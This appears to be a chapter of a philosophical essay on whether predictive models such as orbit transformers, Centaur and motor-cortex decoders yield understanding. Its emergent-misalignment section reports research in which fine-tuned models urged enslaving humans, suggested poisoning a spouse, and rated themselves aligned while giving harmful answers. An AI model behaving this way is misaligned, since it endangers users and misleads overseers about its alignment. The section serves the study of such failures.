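Predicting the effects of interventions comes closer to an explanation than other kinds of prediction do, but it still doesn't amount to one. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain decades before anyone discovered how. The chip experiment in the previous section gave correct results for thousands of stuck transistors without revealing that the chip had an adder. As with other what-if questions, the best test is to predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried, especially on one of the system's parts.

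### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and astronomers could use this to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and a law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

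Physicists can answer questions with Newton's laws that they can't answer with Kepler's ellipses. Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass M. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r moves at a speed of √(GM/r) and needs a speed of √(2GM/r) to escape. Halving M would lower the escape speed to √(GM/r), which is the speed the planet already has, so it would leave the sun for good.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote the bodies' positions as a sequence of numbers. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems not in its training data, its R² was above 0.9999. Its average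 squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

The network doesn't output the law it uses, so Vafa and colleagues trained it on small new tasks and examined how it generalized. In Newton's mechanics, a system's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. If the network had learned to describe orbits by their state, it would have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

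They also trained the network to predict the force itself. Given 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance.

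The network probably had not learned these formulas as laws, since symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when the predictions follow no simple law. As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state, and symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five samples. So the data were good enough to recover the law, and the failure came from the network's predictions.

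Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well without representing the state correctly. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When they then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. To predict legal moves, a network only needs to distinguish boards that allow different moves.

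### A second attempt at Newton's law

Transformers may still be able to learn the mechanism behind an orbit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first experiment represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so the network would learn to cope with small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it was given.

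Newton's laws require only the last two. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³,

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun, with a direction as well as a length. When the network saw only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force almost exactly from its internal activity, with an R² of about 0.999. When it saw 100, this fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The first network had become more like Newton and the second more like Kepler. The second also made better predictions, because noise in any single position matters less when there are 100 of them.

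This result should be treated with caution, partly because the problem was easier than the original one. All the planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on a planet's position. Also, the force can be read from the network's activity, but that doesn't prove the network uses it. Finally, Liu and colleagues knew to look for a force because Newton had already found it, and they point out that their method only works if researchers know what to look for.

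### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a language model called Centaur that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. The training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

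Their main measure of accuracy is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over all choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that assigned equal probability to each of two options would score 0.69.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
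| The people (10 per cent of participants, held out of training) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options in a gambling task (three instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new people, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for the choice the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. The improvement is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. The 0.98 in the third row may make the specialised model look worse than it is, because Binz and colleagues had set its parameters using the two-option task. Centaur's training had also included gambling tasks with more than three options.

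The first row of the table tests predictions under the same conditions, and the other rows test them under new conditions. Changing the task is also an intervention, but on the participant's situation rather than their mind. To work out how a memory injury would change people's choices, a psychologist needs a model with a part that represents memory, and no one has identified such a part in Centaur.

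In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the dataset, but their main objection is that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought and so can't lead to a theory of it. A real theory of memory rules some results out. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce such a pattern as easily as the real one, and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. If Centaur's predictions had been no better than chance, they add, the fault could have been in the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion weights, and none of these is a claim about the mind. They therefore conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's choices doesn't show that Centaur works the way human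 cognition does.

Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur fails to predict behaviour that isn't human. In a study of four economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35 per cent. This shows that the finished model is specific to people, but it doesn't address Orr and colleagues' concern, which is about what the model could have learned. If the training data had come from the artificial agent, the same procedure might well have produced a good model of the agent.

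The better reply is that Centaur can help people find an explanation even if it isn't one. Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and say someone still has to turn it into one. Their example is an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

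They turned this rule into a model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 (lower is better), so they looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people chose the product that had fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert.

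Suppose the best expert likes only product A, while the second and third experts like only product B. Counting the ratings gives A one point and B two. If each expert counts half as much as the one before, A has 1 point and B has 0.75. The suggested rule uses only the count here, because there is no tie. Binz and colleagues replaced it with a weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, B leads by 0.375 points instead of 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A more often than the suggested rule does. The model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and can be stated in one sentence: people consider both how many experts like a product and how reliable those experts are.

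This was one task with fewer than 100 participants, so success here doesn't show that the method would work for all 160 experiments. But it does show a good use for a model that nobody understands, because Centaur showed how much of people's behaviour was predictable and which choices the current explanation got wrong.

### Chirimuuta's trade-off

Chirimuuta argues that the most predictive models in neuroscience have become the least helpful for understanding the brain. Her main example is the motor cortex, a brain region that helps control movement. Engineers who build robotic arms for paralysed people record from neurons in this region and use a program called a decoder to work out which movement the person intends. Some neuroscientists regard successful decoding as a test of whether we understand what the neurons encode.

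Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced an early decoder, the population vector algorithm, in 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. If the intended direction is θ and neuron i prefers θᵢ, its firing rate is

rateᵢ = bᵢ + aᵢ cos(θ − θᵢ),

where bᵢ is its average rate and aᵢ is the size of the effect. The decoder draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, with a length given by how far the neuron is above its average rate (the arrow points backwards if the neuron is below it), and adds up the arrows.

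In a simple example, four neurons prefer right, up, left and down and have the same aᵢ. If the person intends to move up and to the right at 45 degrees, the arrows add up to exactly 45 degrees because the preferred directions are evenly spread. With two more neurons that prefer right, the arrows add up to about 27 degrees for the same intention, so the arm would move too far to the right.

Chirimuuta reports that neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false, since typical neurons don't follow the cosine rule and their preferred directions aren't evenly spread. The second error matters when researchers reconstruct past movements from recordings, but it matters less when a person is controlling the arm, because their brain adjusts to the resulting bias. Later decoders used a Kalman filter, which combines the neural signals with a prediction of where the arm is heading. Neural networks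 then made decoding much more accurate, but how they arrive at a particular answer is often unclear.

Chirimuuta uses a criterion from de Regt to judge how much scientists understand. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. The population vector easily meets this criterion, since anyone who knows how it works can see that too many right-preferring neurons will bias the result to the right. A neural network usually doesn't, because scientists can only find out what it will do by running it. She takes this trade-off between prediction and understanding as evidence that understanding often depends on idealizations.

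David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, raised a similar concern about science in general in a notice for a workshop there. He writes that machines are very bad at explaining things and that we now face significant limits to our understanding. He leaves open whether technology will overcome these limits or make understanding irrelevant. His co-organiser Brendan Tracey is more direct and sees a growing conflict between understanding and prediction. In these remarks, both describe a trend but don't argue that the conflict is unavoidable.

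### Is the trade-off necessary?

There is a simple argument for a weak version of the trade-off. Let A be all possible models of a system and I the ones that people find intelligible. Since every model in I is also in A,

lowest error in A ≤ lowest error in I.

Requiring a model to be intelligible can therefore never improve the best achievable accuracy, but it doesn't always reduce it. With limited data, a simple model may even predict better in practice, because a flexible one can fit chance patterns in the data.

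Whether a model that is easier to understand predicts less accurately depends on the system. In the product experiment, the rule that fits in a sentence did as well as Centaur. In the orbit experiments, using ordinary coordinates gave the network a correct map of space and improved its predictions. The Newtonian network predicted less accurately than the Keplerian one, but Liu and colleagues had let it see only two noisy positions. An astronomer with 100 positions can look for the orbit that obeys Newton's law and best fits all of them, so she doesn't have to choose between the law and the data. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation after researchers had built his laws of motion into it.

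Predicting the motor cortex accurately may require giving up some intelligibility, because there is no guarantee that a short formula describes what the neurons do. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about networks that recognise objects gives a reason to expect many more cases like this. Even so, Chirimuuta's evidence covers only the models that neuroscientists have built so far. What counts as intelligible can also change. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that an idea one generation finds unintelligible can become the basis of the next generation's science. A laboratory can also always keep both models, using the network to control the arm and the simpler model to reason about the neurons.

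### Can an opaque model give understanding?

Philosophers disagree about what someone gains from a model that predicts well but whose workings she can't follow. Michael Strevens has the strictest view. He argues that a person understands a phenomenon only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. On his view, a psychologist who has only Centaur's predictions doesn't understand the choices it predicts at all.

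De Regt agrees that prediction isn't enough, but he requires an intelligible theory rather than a correct explanation. He and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that always predicts correctly but never reveals how. They argued that it wouldn't count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about. On Strevens's view, the population vector is a doubtful source of understanding because it rests on false assumptions, but de Regt can accept it because scientists can reason with it.

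In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan defends opaque models, arguing that our understanding is usually limited by uncertainty about the link between a model and the world rather than by ignorance of how the model works inside. For example, dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected to whether it is cancerous, so a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs can add to their understanding of that connection. She contrasts this with a network that was supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Nobody has good evidence that face shape is connected to sexual orientation, and the network could have been responding to hairstyles or camera angles, so we learn very little from it, however accurate it is.

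Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. The skin-cancer network may help a doctor see that appearance and disease are connected. To understand why a particular lesion is cancerous, or which features matter and how, she would need to know what the network is doing. This seems right. Evidence for the link gives the doctor good reason to trust the network's answer about the next photograph, but she still can't answer what-if questions herself. She would have to run the network again to learn how its answer would change if the lesion had a smoother edge.

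Sullivan's point about links is still useful because researchers can test such links. Many neuroscientists treat the layers of an image-recognition network as a model of successive stages in the visual system. Colaço and colleagues describe a study in which Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tested this by replacing activity inside a network with brain activity. Even activity from early visual areas helped the network categorise images only when the researchers fed it into a late layer, which is evidence against a neat match between layers and stages. Colaço and colleagues recommend asking which phenomenon a model is meant to explain and which of its features are meant to match the real system. By that standard, Centaur's link to the brain is weak. Binz and colleagues found that their training made its internal activity better at predicting brain scans, but as Orr and colleagues object, this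 required fitting a separate statistical model for each person and brain region.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a less demanding standard. A person or machine has "systematic understanding" of a property of a system if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the system, connects the model to the system in a stable way, and uses the model to make reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list and supports predictions clearly better than chance. The tenant doesn't meet this standard by only looking up old entries in her log, but she begins to meet it once she notices that the heating starts earlier on cold evenings and uses this to predict the heating on an evening unlike any in the log.

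Freeborn doesn't claim that this is enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, such as knowing a mechanism. He thinks neural networks often have systematic understanding, but that it is fractured into many pieces that each work in a limited area, instead of resting on a few general principles. The orbit network fits this description, since it predicted positions very well and forces very badly. But his standard requires whoever understands a system to have the internal model themselves. An astronomer who only reads positions off the network's output doesn't meet it, even though the predictions are reliable, because the model is in the computer.

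## When is it enough to know what a system does and what it is for?

Most people who use a heating system, a car or a language model cannot calculate what it will do next and know little about how it works inside. They can still use it because they know what it is for and how to operate it. Both kinds of knowledge count as functional understanding. In everyday life people usually have both, as the flatmate does, but a person can have either one without the other.

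### Purpose without skill, skill without purpose

A patient knows that doctors use chest X-rays to look for disease, but she can't find the tumour in one. Conversely, during the Second World War, many young women with no scientific training ran the calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the atomic bomb. Their supervisors taught them to turn the dials to keep certain needles in range, but didn't tell them what the machines did. In a production contest, the women beat the physicists who had developed the machines.

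In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, Stuart calls practical understanding "pragmatic understanding" and complains that most philosophers have set it aside. Khalifa, for instance, grants in a footnote that someone can understand how to play the guitar, but drops the subject because such understanding explains nothing.

Philosophers who discuss practical understanding disagree about what it consists of. John Bengson thinks it is an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next. By that standard, the calutron operators had little of it. Stuart objects that skill often comes first, and cites a four-year study of ecologists who became skilled before anyone had spelled out their methods. But he doesn't count every ability as understanding. A person with sharp eyesight sees more detail in an X-ray than a person with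 poor eyesight, but doesn't understand it any better. For Stuart, understanding requires a skill that someone has worked to acquire and can control, like a radiologist's skill at reading X-rays. The operators' skill with the dials probably qualifies too, at least for the adjustments they had practised.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of what it takes to understand a system's purpose. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that a full explanation of any information-processing system must cover what task the system performs and why, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure.

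Marr's example was a cash register. Its task is addition, and he explained why by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods shouldn't matter. Paying for them in two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets all these conditions. The procedure might be the one children learn, which starts with the right-hand column and carries a one when necessary. The physical parts might be gears or transistors.

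A description of a system at one level doesn't determine the description at the level below. Knowing that a working register adds is enough to predict that it will give 12 for 7 + 5, whatever it is made of, but not enough to predict its mistakes. A register that adds column by column but loses its carries will get 12 + 5 right and give 2 for 7 + 5, an error that makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure.

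Marr thought that neuroscientists neglected the task a system performs, and compared them to people who try to understand flight by studying only feathers. The chip study supports him, because even with a complete list of transistors, nobody found the adder without looking for addition. His advice is harder to follow when nobody knows the task. This can be the case for a brain region, which has no written specification and no equivalent of the shopkeeper who can explain what a cash register is for.

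### A chess program, seen three ways

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in how we predict systems than in how we explain them. He described three stances we can take towards the same thing, and one of his main examples was a chess computer. In the physical stance, we predict what it will do from its parts and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers built it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals and assume it will act rationally.

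Suppose a simple chess program runs on the MOS 6502, the chip from Jonas and Kording's study. For each move it could make, the program examines every reply and then every move it could make next. It scores each resulting position by adding up the value of its own pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracting the opponent's total. It picks the move that guarantees the highest score, however the opponent replies.

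A chess player who knows nothing about computers can predict what a chess program will do by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the program as if it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. If a pawn attacks the program's queen, she can predict that it will move the queen unless it has a better move. The prediction takes a few seconds and holds for any competent chess program on any machine, but it is vague when several moves are about equally good. Against a much stronger program, she can safely predict that she will lose, but she can't predict the moves that will beat her, because if she could, she could play equally well herself.

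Now she leaves a pawn where the program's queen can take it, planning a quiet reply that cuts off the queen's retreat so that she can capture it on her next move. The intentional stance predicts that the program will leave the pawn alone, because a rational player would. But the program searches only three half-moves ahead (its own move, her reply and its next move), and the queen falls on the fourth. At the end of this search the program is a pawn ahead, so it takes the pawn if nothing else scores higher, as the design stance predicts. The design stance takes more work, because she has to learn how the program searches, but she doesn't have to repeat the search. With about 35 legal moves in each position, she would have to check about 35³ = 42,875 sequences.

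The design stance also fails if a transistor in the chip's adder sticks. The program then gets some of its sums wrong and may give away a rook, and nothing in the code would explain why. The physical stance covers this case, but it requires an enormous amount of calculation. If the program needs 1,000 ticks of the chip's clock for each sequence, one move takes about 43 million ticks. With 3,510 transistors, that makes about 150 billion transistor states to work out, far too many to do by hand.

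Dennett also described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was true and useful to an opponent, although the tendency came from many rules working together and wasn't written in any line of the code. So a description of a system's goals can be accurate even if nobody can point to the part that contains them.

### Why it is possible to leave so much out

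People can predict a computer's chess move while ignoring its 150 billion transistor states. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, which means that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through their overall behaviour.

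Simon illustrated this with heat in a building. Imagine two rooms, A and B, on either side of a wall, and divide each into a half next to the wall and a half away from it. The temperatures of a room's two halves approach each other at a rate a, and heat passes through the wall at a much lower rate b. Let a be 6 per hour and b be 0.2 per hour. A difference between the halves of one room then shrinks by half in about three and a half minutes. After that, the average temperatures of the rooms very nearly follow

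d(T_A − T_B)/dt = −b(T_A − T_B),

and the difference between them takes about three and a half hours to halve. If room A is 10 degrees warmer than room B, the two halves of room A differ by less than 0.2 degrees, so two temperatures do the work of four. This is why the heating engineer can usually treat a room as having a single temperature. If someone knocks down the wall, b becomes about as large as a, and she has to keep track of the halves again.

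Chip designers create this kind of separation on purpose. The chess program depends only on the adder producing correct sums, so the adder's other details don't matter unless a transistor sticks. Evolution and training don't guarantee the same separation. A later section discusses whether researchers have found separable parts, called circuits, inside neural networks.

A gas allows even more to be left out. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and it takes six numbers to give the position and velocity of each one. The ideal gas law,

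PV = NkT,

uses only the pressure P, the volume V, the number of molecules N, the temperature T and a constant k. Describing a system by a few large-scale variables in this way is called coarse-graining, and it can work even when the paths of individual molecules are hopeless to predict. If we squeeze the gas into half the volume at the same temperature, the law correctly says that the pressure will double.

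### Must understanding be true?

The ideal gas law is also false, because it assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other at a distance. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations, and they disagree about whether someone who relies on them understands the gas.

Catherine Elgin thinks that an idealization can give us understanding, and that understanding therefore doesn't have to be strictly true. She compares an idealization to a paint sample in a hardware store. A sample of jonquil yellow may be slightly off, but it still shows a customer what the color looks like. In the same way, the gas law shows one feature of real gases while getting others wrong. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that any real system contains far more causal patterns than a person can follow, so scientists pick out the ones that interest them and misrepresent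 the rest.

Michael Strevens requires an explanation to be correct, so he argues that idealizations convey something true, namely which factors make no difference. Setting the long-range forces between molecules to zero indicates that they don't matter for the relation between pressure and volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Strevens and Potochnik may partly be talking about different things. Potochnik wants to explain how a particular gas in a particular container behaves, while Strevens wants to explain the more abstract fact that it expanded.

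Potochnik's description fits ordinary practice better, because many useful simplifications leave out things that matter a little. Treating the room as having a single temperature ignores differences that matter to the person who sits by the window. But Strevens's idea is more useful for deciding when a simple account is enough, because we can check it against a particular question. At 20 °C, carbon dioxide turns into a liquid at about 57 times atmospheric pressure. The ideal gas law can't predict this, because it sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and that attraction holds the liquid together.

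### When the purpose is no longer a guide

The same idea explains the main objection to purpose-level accounts. Details that make no difference while a system works normally may matter a lot when it breaks or is used in new conditions, and someone who knows only its purpose may not notice the change. Until the sun fell on the sensor, the flatmate had no reason to doubt that the heating would hold 20 degrees.

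Dennett answers that we can switch to a lower stance when a higher one fails. That works for the chess program because someone has the code and the circuit diagram. It is much harder with a language model, because no engineer decided what its weights should do. Companies usually describe these models by their purpose, as assistants that help people and refuse dangerous requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found that such a description can fail badly after a small change.

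### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained them a little further on a small dataset. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the data as 6,000 programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

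The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Someone who thought of it as an assistant that writes bad code would not have expected these answers. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, 20 per cent of its answers were clearly misaligned, meaning malicious or hostile to human interests, and on a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

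According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, a control model trained on secure code for the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a second control model, trained on the same insecure code but with the requests changed so that users asked for it for educational purposes. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment; it mattered whether the user had asked for it. Variety in the data also mattered, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

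The researchers did not expect this finding, which Betley told Quanta Magazine was "totally accidental". They had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and began to look for wider problems only after the fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and these researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence than the group's own surprise because they come from other specialists. Those specialists knew what the models were for and how to train them, but neither kind of functional understanding had led them to expect the result.

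### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that the training changed what sort of character the model plays. To predict text, a language model has to learn how many kinds of people write, including villains and cynics. Further training then teaches it to answer as one character, the helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) predicts that training a model to give a certain answer to a prompt will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that prompt that way. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious. The result of the educational control also fits this prediction, because someone who writes such flaws for a security class is only doing what the class requires.

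This amounts to Dennett's intentional stance with a different agent. Predicting from the assistant's official goals gave the wrong answer, while predicting from a saboteur's goals gives roughly the right one. But the insecure-code result was already known when Marks and colleagues wrote down the rule, so fitting that result is weak evidence for the rule. They also say they are unsure how complete the account is.

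Experiments on the models' internal activity provide better evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad code or bad advice, and found the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the words of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

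The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activity rose with as little as 5 per cent bad data, while the usual tests still found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. They note that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

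Later work has repeated the main result in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of persona-related directions in the activity of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence that the directions help cause the misalignment, at least in that model.

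### How well it predicts new cases

A persona explanation should also let us predict which other kinds of training will have this effect, and its record is mixed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated such features in four open models. They found stories about villains and domination, as the explanation would lead us to expect. But training models on these human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, whereas training them on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material did. A defender could reasonably reply that a villain in a story isn't the assistant, so the story gives a model little information about the assistant's character. But the persona explanation would have seemed equally natural if the stories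 had made the models misaligned.

The rule also doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six harmful datasets and asked each copy 150 times whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet given ten attempts at each test question, the copy trained on insecure code produced at least one harmful answer to 65 per cent of the questions, the legal copy to 92 per cent and the security copy to 97 per cent. These three may have been lying, as a villain might, but the rule gave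 no way to predict which datasets would have this effect.

Other researchers doubt that a new character fully explains the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats it as an erosion of the model's safety training. That can't fully explain it either, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a retrained GPT-4o that gave an odd but hardly villainous answer when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, promising mandatory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers".

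The rates depend on the AI judge that labels answers as misaligned. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different versions and settings of the judge, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model on harmless but peculiar data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and found misalignment in 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers. This doesn't refute the result of Betley and colleagues, who used a different model and different scoring and found no misalignment in their secure-code control. But without a control, a rate of a few per cent is poor evidence of a malicious persona.

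The most exact predictions so far come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the repair rate would rise to 54 per cent.

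Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. Some models were exceptions. When the researchers trained the models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, one had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

These are real predictions about models left out of the fitting, but they depend little on the idea of a character. Researchers have to measure both subjects in several models before they can draw the line, just as the tenant needed two winters of records to predict her boiler. The line for medicine and home repairs lets them estimate how a new model will behave on those two subjects. Nobody could have used it in 2025 to predict that a model trained on insecure code would recommend antifreeze muffins.

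## Has any neural network been completely understood?

The persona experiments linked one kind of misbehaviour to a few patterns inside large language models and left the rest of those models unexplained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write of neural networks in general that "we do not understand how they work". Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internals. It has come closest to complete understanding with very small networks that do a single task, and the best candidate for a completely understood network is one that adds numbers.

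### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It has about 227,000 weights, and Nanda and colleagues claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm that these weights carry out.

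According to them, the network works in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 360° × k × a / 113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two angles x and y with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
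3. For every candidate answer c, with angle z, it computes cos(x + y − z). This is 1 if c is right and usually less if c is wrong.
4. It adds up each candidate's scores at the five frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14. After we remove whole turns, 100 becomes 140.2° and 50 becomes 70.1°. The cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and the sines are 0.640 and 0.940. So

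cos(x + y) = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.86,

sin(x + y) = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) ≈ −0.50.

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is also the angle for 37 at this frequency, so 37 scores 1. But 45 scores 0.998, because its angle is only 3.2° away. A single frequency leaves too little room between right and wrong answers, and the other four are there to separate them:

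| Frequency | 37 (correct) | 45 | 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 53, though 21 ties with it. The table weights every frequency equally, while the real network weights some slightly more than others.

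### Testing the explanation

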